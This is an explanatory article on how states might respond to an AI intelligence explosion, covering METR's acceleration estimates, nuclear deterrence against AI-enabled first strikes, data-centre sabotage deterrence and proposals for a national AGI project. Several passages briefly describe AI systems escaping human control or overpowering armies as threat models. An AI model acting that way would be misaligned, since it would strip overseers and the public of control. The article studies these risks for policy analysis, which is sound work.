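# How governments might respond to a rapid AI intelligence explosion: deterrence, data-centre protection and the race between states

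## What an intelligence explosion is and why it concerns national security

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and each generation speeds up the development of the next. This concerns governments because a state that hosted such a process might pull far ahead of its rivals within months, in military technology and many other areas. Analysts have therefore begun to ask whether states that saw one coming would race, take control of their own AI companies, sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres, or agree on limits. Much of this thinking borrows from nuclear strategy. Nobody has yet observed a full intelligence explosion, and researchers dispute how fast one would go and where it would stop.

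### From one machine to a population of researchers

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's conclusion depends on two premises. The first is that people can build the first such machine. The second, which most later debate has been about, is that each gain in design skill is large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

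Today's version of the idea replaces Good's single machine with many AI systems working in parallel. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a developer with enough chips can run many thousands of copies at once, all writing code and running experiments, and no single copy has to be exceptionally intelligent. The process could begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, and lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the feedback loop could involve hardware as well as software, if AI systems improve chips and the ability to manufacture them at scale. They think the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on are arguably an early stage of this process.

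### The arithmetic

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the process an "intelligence recursion". They calculate that if AI systems doing AI research made the field move ten times as fast, one year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace. A country's six-month lead over a rival, which normally means a slightly better product, would then be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

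That calculation holds the speed-up fixed at ten. In a feedback loop the speed-up grows, and a toy model shows that the outcome depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI multiplies research speed by *s*, and each improvement takes *d* times as much work as the one before. If the first improvement takes a year, the next takes *d/s* years, the one after that (*d/s*)² years, and so on. If *s* = 2 and *d* = 1, the waits are a year, six months, three months and so on, and their total never exceeds two years, however many generations follow. If *d* equals *s*, every improvement takes a year and progress doesn't accelerate. If *d* is larger than *s*, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

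In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how quickly AI could add to research effort. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI and human effort were equal, a year later AI effort would be 25 times as large and human effort would have barely changed, so the total would have grown about thirteenfold. Progress would not keep pace with effort, because discoveries get harder, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth on that scale would probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments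 are hard to speed up.

### How close it is in December 2026

The best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, which published two relevant reports in November 2026.

METR's "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold a year. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Models are weaker at the judgement that research also requires. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the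 designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The other report is about a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR spent some 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR estimated the company's models were getting better at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. The estimate is imprecise, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at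 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

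- A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If software alone is behind the doubling, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
- Software advances need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold.
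- Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which pushes the present figure to around ten.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, but it sits close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Anthropic has since declared that it has met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. The company can meet the threshold by observing such a pace or by expecting it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's wording on this changed across the filings for its stock-market flotation. On 9 November the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, basing this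 on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The declaration is partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasting evidence for others to judge it.

At least one frontier AI project (a company or state effort to build the most capable AI systems) appears to be progressing about twice as fast as before. A tenfold speed-up is still hypothetical.

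### The dispute over speed and ceiling

Whether twofold becomes tenfold depends on how *s* compares with *d* in the toy model, and informed people disagree widely about it. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many estimates have since moved earlier. Some recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

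Some of the doubts are about measurement. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so claims of exponential progress or of a plateau lack a proper unit. The objection applies to METR's finding at Anthropic, because "twice as fast" compares two slopes on an index, and a different index might give a different ratio. It is weaker against the observation that models now finish work that takes a skilled person days.

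Other doubts are about the world outside the laboratory. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that good ideas must still pass through procurement and production. This delay matters a great deal for military power, because a design for a missile interceptor protects nobody until factories have built the interceptors and crews have learned to use them. Cyberweapons face much less of it.

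MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, and that better algorithms might add a further factor of 1,000, for a combined ten-million-fold increase in effective computing power. They also estimate that GPT-4 used between 100,000 and one million times as much effective computing power as GPT-2, which wrote grammatical but nonsensical text. Current systems therefore seem to have a lot of room to improve before reaching these limits.

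### The three fears that bring in governments

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the threats to national security into those from rival states, AI systems that nobody controls, and terrorists or other rogue actors.

Rival states fear that the first state to have superintelligence could use it to speed up every kind of military research at once. At the extreme, that state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position indefinitely. A government that believes this has reason both to race and to stop whichever state is ahead.

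Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, threatens every state, no matter which one caused it. A government might therefore fear a rival losing control of its AI as much as it fears the rival succeeding. An intelligence explosion would make the danger worse because developers would have less time to test each generation before the next arrived, and the systems being tested would be doing much of the work.

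The third fear is the spread of dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about small groups using AI to make biological weapons or to attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. The great powers share an interest in preventing this, since none of them gains if terrorists acquire a pathogen.

Faster technological change would make all of this harder to manage, because diplomacy does not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century unfolding ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union spent 13 days finding a way to avoid nuclear war, would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

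### What there is to guard or attack

Military force cannot contain software ideas, because people carry them in their heads. But an intelligence explosion would also need a great deal of physical equipment, most of it in places that a foreign intelligence service can find.

The central input is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Chips are one of the two factors in the calculation that gave 25-fold growth in the AI population, so a state that loses half its chips can run only about half as many AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age, as the scarce material through which states can control a technology. They also point out that Taiwan, where much of the production is based, is vulnerable.

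Data centres are the buildings that hold the chips, along with the cooling and networking that let thousands of chips work on one task. The largest use as much electricity as a city, so they depend on substations, transmission lines or power plants of their own. Their owners cannot easily hide or move them, and replacing specialised equipment can take months or longer.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a different sort of asset because whoever copies them has the model. Producing them can cost billions of dollars, yet they fit on a few storage drives. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, perhaps without the owner noticing. A bomb does little to weights that are backed up elsewhere. Governments therefore need different kinds of protection to prevent damage to buildings and copying of weights.

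### The vocabulary of deterrence

Strategists who write about these assets mostly use terms from the Cold War. Deterrence means discouraging an act, and it takes two forms. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate. In the 1950s, the United States threatened to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union itself. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. The NATO divisions in West Germany served this purpose to the extent that they kept Soviet planners from counting on a quick conquest.

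The threat of punishment deters an attack only if the victim could still carry it out afterwards. A state has a second-strike capability when it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Submarines carrying Polaris missiles gave the United States this capability from 1960, because Soviet forces could not reliably find them. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached this condition by about the end of the 1960s, and in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation.

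A preventive attack is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A preemptive attack responds to an attack thought to be imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of much of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a shift in power that may come in a year or two. Bombing a data centre to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence would ordinarily count as preventive. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that relies on states threatening this kind of sabotage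 in advance.

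## Whether the first state with superintelligence could dominate the others

Most proposals for racing or sabotage assume that the first state to reach superintelligence could dictate to the others. Whether it could do so depends mainly on nuclear weapons, because a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse its demands, even if it has fallen far behind in everything else.

### What would count as dominance

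A decisive strategic advantage is a very demanding standard. It has to be permanent, and under the definition that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, it must extend "across all levers of power". Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, offers a narrower test that is easier to apply. A state has a decisive advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By that test, the United States would not have a decisive advantage if it could disarm China but not Russia.

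A large economic lead is far from enough for one state to dominate another. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has not been able to impose its will on Russia or North Korea on matters they care about deeply.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority in conflict below the nuclear threshold, for example in cyberwarfare or with drones. A state with this superiority could defeat most countries, since most have no nuclear weapons. It might also take disputed territory from a nuclear power, but it could not safely march on that power's capital.

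### The argument for dominance

The fullest case for dominance is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It rests on five premises:

1. One state reaches superintelligence before any other.
2. Its lead lasts long enough to matter.
3. It turns the lead into weapons or industrial output.
4. Those weapons can prevent or absorb nuclear retaliation.
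5. The state is willing to use them, or to threaten to.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a 17% chance.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the gap in military technology at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would create a gap of that size.

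But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is evidence only for dominance in non-nuclear war. Aschenbrenner recognises that his argument must also cover nuclear-armed states. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. His argument depends mostly on these predictions.

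### Arriving first and staying ahead

One state could plausibly reach superintelligence first. Patell and Guest note that a small lead in AI could compound into a large one. Theft is the obvious threat to that lead. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were so poorly protected in 2024 that China could steal the algorithms or model weights and start its own intelligence explosion. A thief would still need enough chips to run what it had stolen, so theft would narrow a lead but not always close it.

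How long a lead a state needs depends on how fast research goes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a six-month lead would yield five years of progress, which is a quarter or less of the Gulf War gap. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive in a very fast intelligence explosion, but his argument for this relies largely on hacking that shuts down a rival's forces before the leader has built much new hardware. It therefore depends heavily on how well military networks, including nuclear command systems, can withstand cyberattack.

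Keeping a lead forever is even harder. The leader would have to stop its rivals from catching up, and a rival with a working nuclear deterrent can refuse to stop. A permanent lead over nuclear powers therefore depends on overcoming their retaliation.

### From a capable model to national power

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, denies that the conversion would be automatic. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes the arrival of AGI as given and asks how it would change the balance between the United States and China. The technology would have to perform specific valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS identifies five mechanisms through which either country could gain or lose power:

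- Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy would become almost 14 times as large in a decade, which is still a far smaller ratio than the one that has failed to bend North Korea.
- Greater influence over the global information environment.
- New military capabilities.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could cost the leading state dearly because it would be the first to rely on the technology.
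- Downstream political effects. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society, because a country that wins the race could lose cohesion at home.

CNAS is writing about human-level AI, so its caution applies only partly to far more capable systems. The organisational obstacles apply more fully. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well militaries assimilate it. He compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. James Fearon expands on his point about procurement and production in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, arguing that the thousands of decisions involved fall to people who want different things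 and hide what they know.

Superintelligent managers and robotic factories might shorten these delays, but past technologies are a poor guide to how much. Intelligence analysis and cyberattacks largely avoid these delays because they can run on equipment that states already own.

### The routes past a nuclear deterrent

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI would end mutual assured destruction, an argument they also discussed in detail on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could avoid retaliation by destroying its rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disabling the command systems that would order a response, or shooting down the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will help with each of these, but probably not enough to make an attacker safe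 from retaliation.

Submarines are the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, accept that a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. Winter-Levy replies that a search network would need enormous numbers of underwater drones, most of which can't operate for long, and that some sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. Defenders could also broadcast recordings of submarines to create false targets.

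The Cold War gives some support to both sides of the debate. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. This made the submarines vulnerable for a time, but the US never came close to being able to carry out a disarming strike.

A country can protect its mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, without matching its rival's AI. Launchers do look like an easier problem for AI. The United States probably already collects more imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. Better analysis could shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard by orders of magnitude. But crews can respond cheaply by hiding launchers under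 netting, building decoys, driving faster and moving at night or under cloud.

Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under half an hour. Aschenbrenner points out that defenders intercepted "99%" of the roughly 300 missiles Iran fired at Israel in one attack. But long-range nuclear missiles are much faster and carry decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon observes that states that cannot keep out smuggled drugs may not be able to keep out a small nuclear device.

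Attacking command systems is the most plausible route, because AI is already improving cyberattacks and nobody outside government can assess the defences. Delaying retaliation by even a few hours might give the attacker time to destroy the launchers. But the American command system has more than 150 components, some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and states can isolate their most sensitive networks from the internet. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists, and Russia built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

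An attacker also cannot safely test malware on a rival's actual command network, because the test could look like the start of a war. The attacker has to rely on a model of a system that the rival keeps secret.

### What 95% success leaves behind

Suppose a rival has six submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the six searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance that at least one survives. If the attacker also has only a 95% chance of destroying each submarine it finds, the chance of destroying all six falls to 54%.

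Independence is a strong assumption, because a single breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine and a single flaw in the method might hide them all. In the extreme case, where the attacker finds either all six or none, the chance of finding them all rises to 95%. If the misses never coincide, it falls to 70%. The attacker misses 0.3 submarines on average in every case. Positive correlation therefore makes finding all six more likely, but it also makes failure much worse, because in the extreme case the attacker has a 5% chance of missing the whole fleet.

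Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If a defence had a 95% chance of stopping each warhead, an average of ten would get through. Assuming each interception is independent, the chance of stopping all 200 would be about one in 28,000. For even odds of stopping them all, the defence would need to be about 99.65% effective against each warhead.

These figures help explain why Coates concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely even if only one state has powerful AI. Patell and Guest write that an attacker must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold.

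Nuclear strategists disagree about how much damage from retaliation would be unacceptable, which is a political judgement. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless, since the other 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders accept that view, AI could give a state useful leverage long before it made possible a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons.

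### Whether defenders could adapt in time

The sceptics' case relies heavily on countermeasures, which take time. An essay on nuclear deterrence from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a long contest between hiders and finders in which AI would help both. A defender could insert fake imagery into satellite feeds or send out underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Any decisive lead might therefore be brief and hard for the leading state to recognise.

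That is reassuring if both sides keep adapting. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *superintelligence vs the second strike*, argues that past deterrents survived because new weapons arrived slowly. If the United States had acquired a complete intercontinental missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) likewise argues that a large AI lead could undermine the logic of deterrence that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

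Submarine schedules show how serious the timing problem could be. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that a decade brings a century of progress at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines and keep them in service until late in this century. In this scenario, before the last submarine entered service, sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of the submarine's life. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, add that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. They propose preparing a wide variety of delivery methods so that no single discovery could defeat them all, though they admit that this could start an arms race.

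Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede much of this. They compare how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt, and accept that a very fast intelligence explosion could create dangerous periods before rivals adapt. A rival might not notice that such a period had begun. It would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean, but it might miss a sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data that it already collects.

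Some limits would remain however quickly AI advanced. For example, a superintelligence could not predict a route that a commander chose by tossing a coin in private. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable for any machine. Winter-Levy hesitates to go that far, but the case against dominance requires only that the attacker cannot be sure the strike would succeed.

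The sceptics have the stronger case if progress is gradual, because cheap measures can protect a deterrent and an attacker has to succeed almost everywhere at once. If decades of progress arrive within a year or two, their confidence is much harder to justify. Even then, the evidence supports at most a temporary opportunity to dominate, and its size is unknown.

### Whether the leader would use it

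*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a first strike in which the striker either succeeds, with probability π, and wins a prize worth V, or fails and suffers nuclear destruction, a loss of D. Leaving aside upfront costs, the strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than D(1 − π)/π, so a smaller prize requires a higher chance of success. With the 74% chance from the submarine example, the prize would have to be worth more than about a third of the loss from nuclear destruction. With a 95% chance, it would have to be worth more than about a twentieth.

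The same paper then drops this penalty for the AGI race because it assumes that the winner achieves "absolute domination" and the loser has no second strike. The case for dropping it is weaker if AI might not be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

A real leader could not be sure that a first strike would succeed. Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to fire hundreds or thousands of warheads based on a claim that nobody could test. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such a strike.

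The leading state might prefer to make threats. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome, such as a government fighting for its survival, can outbid a much stronger opponent. This holds only while the weaker side has a working nuclear deterrent. North Korea's success in resisting pressure shows that wealth cannot overcome such a deterrent, but it doesn't show that the deterrent would survive superintelligence.

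### When the belief is enough

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that fears a disarming strike could therefore launch a preventive attack even if its rival could not carry out such a strike. Because of the same worry, Patell and Guest propose that the United States commit itself not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival.

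War could also start without any state planning to prevent a rival's rise. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Fearon considers this more likely than a calculated bid for dominance. A government that fears for its command system may also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons. This protects its deterrent but makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

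According to a workshop summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Russian and Chinese leaders currently generally think that the strategic balance is moving in their favour, because they have modernised their nuclear forces to withstand American precision weapons and missile defences. Their confidence also benefits the United States. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that trust their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. American officials could damage that trust just by promising a war-winning AI, and both Lalwani and the Modern War Institute essay advise caution about such claims.

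## Frontier AI as a national project

A government that expects superintelligence to settle the balance of power is unlikely to leave it entirely to private companies. In the United States those companies own the leading models, employ the researchers and pay for the data centres, so the state would have to step in from outside. It could do this in several ways:

- Buying services: an agency pays to use a company's models, and the company keeps control of them. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems.
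- Controlling releases: officials decide which models a company may offer, when, and to whom.
- Securing private laboratories: the government vets staff, looks for spies and guards the buildings, while the company goes on directing the research.
- Pooling compute: several companies put their chips into one effort under government leadership, perhaps through a joint venture.
- Full nationalisation: the state owns the laboratories and the model weights, and the researchers work for it.

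The best-known proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project" combine tight security with pooled compute and stop short of nationalisation.

### The case for a project

Aschenbrenner makes the case for frontier AI as a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He mainly forecasts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would still control AI less tightly than nuclear weapons, since private firms make parts for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

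He also thinks such a project is necessary, and that security alone is almost reason enough. A company facing the full effort of Chinese intelligence would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for its data centres, much of which only a government can provide. His second reason is that a chief executive should not command an AI system that could defeat an army. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas the special governance arrangements at AI laboratories, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Finally, competing companies would struggle to agree to delay a training run for safety, whereas the leaders of a single project could decide to do so themselves.

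In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI its top recommendation (quoted in AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*).

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is the most detailed plan. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris concluded that if one department were to oversee a project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, given its experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run a frontier laboratory day to day, so under the plan companies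 would build the AI. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

Much of the evidence in the Gladstone report comes from anonymous sources, and long passages are redacted, so readers have to take a good deal of it on trust. The security argument also doesn't show that a national project is needed, since Harris and Harris list protective measures that the government could take immediately without one. They also hold that a project could succeed only alongside active operations to delay and disrupt Chinese AI work, which gives China an obvious reason to treat the whole project as hostile.

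### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

The US atomic bomb project started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond to AI in a similar way, doing little at first and then a great deal at once. The two cases are less alike in other respects.

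A superintelligence project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. Most members of Congress and Vice President Truman did not know about that project, although Soviet spies did. A modern project could conceal some of its methods, but probably not its existence. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted on this point agreed that it would use too much energy to hide from China. Splitting it among several states would not solve the problem, because intelligence specialists considered the links between sites too vulnerable.

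Money would also be a bigger obstacle than it was for the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. That was roughly 1% of American output in a single wartime year, and less than the cost of the B-29 bomber. The four largest American data-centre companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about 2% of the country's annual output, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). When Harris and Harris wrote, large data-centre companies were spending $300 billion a year, already almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending. No president could slip a sum this large into the military budget, as a wartime president could with the cost of the bomb.

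The atomic bomb's designers included many refugees from fascist Europe, and they were working during a world war. AI researchers have extremely well-paid alternatives to joining a national project. Many researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom strict vetting might exclude. A shortage of researchers would matter less once an intelligence explosion was under way, but the project would need them before then.

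The largest difference between the Manhattan Project and a national AI project may be who owns the knowledge. Scientists had published the basic physics of fission before the war, but the US government paid for most of the work of turning it into a weapon and owned the plants involved. In 1946 Congress made weapon design information secret by law, regardless of who had produced it. With AI, private companies hold the methods and the model weights, and their investors expect a return. The government would have to buy this knowledge, license it or seize it. Some of it has already spread abroad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's best publicly available one on many tests.

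### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the best-known argument against a national project, contends that racing is extremely dangerous if its supporters' own assumptions are true. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

The first danger is war. China or Russia might attack an American project before it could undo their nuclear deterrents, perhaps with a limited strike that they hoped would not lead to nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and find a problem with each:

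- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might hide how close it was. The project's energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might believe that they could still win. But that requires a very close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

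Espionage poses a similar dilemma. The United States loses its lead if rivals can steal the results, but preventing theft gives them more reason to use force.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage is likely only if AI improves very suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual advance. A sudden advance is the hardest kind to control, and losing control would do the most harm in this case because, by assumption, the system could overwhelm every army. The third danger is that whoever commanded such a system could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad.

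Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. This claim depends on the game models in the next section. Their argument is effective against the view that racing is the safe choice, but it does not by itself show that racing is worse than holding back, as one of their own examples illustrates. Suppose the United States has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which American leaders consider as bad as losing control. Based on these numbers alone, they would build it.

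The risk of war can reverse the result. If racing also brings an independent 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%, slightly worse than the 80% chance from holding back. A reliable agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make restraint much better than racing. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the trap is a reason to take war and agreements seriously, but it does not by itself show whether a state should race.

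Supporters of a national project can also cite Harris and Harris, who point out that a private company close to superintelligence would invite theft and sabotage too, so leaving the work in private hands does not remove the danger. This is fair, but a state project that openly aims for dominance gives a rival much clearer grounds for alarm than a company selling software does. Concentrating the work at a few secure sites also makes it easier to cripple in a single attack.

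*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner frames AI so thoroughly as a matter of national security that he does not properly consider pausing its development.

### Who would control it at home

One difficulty with Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command is that the checks on the American military work partly because a coup needs many people to cooperate, any of whom can refuse. A coup using an army of AI systems might need very few people. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Designing those principles takes time and public debate, which a secret race does not allow.

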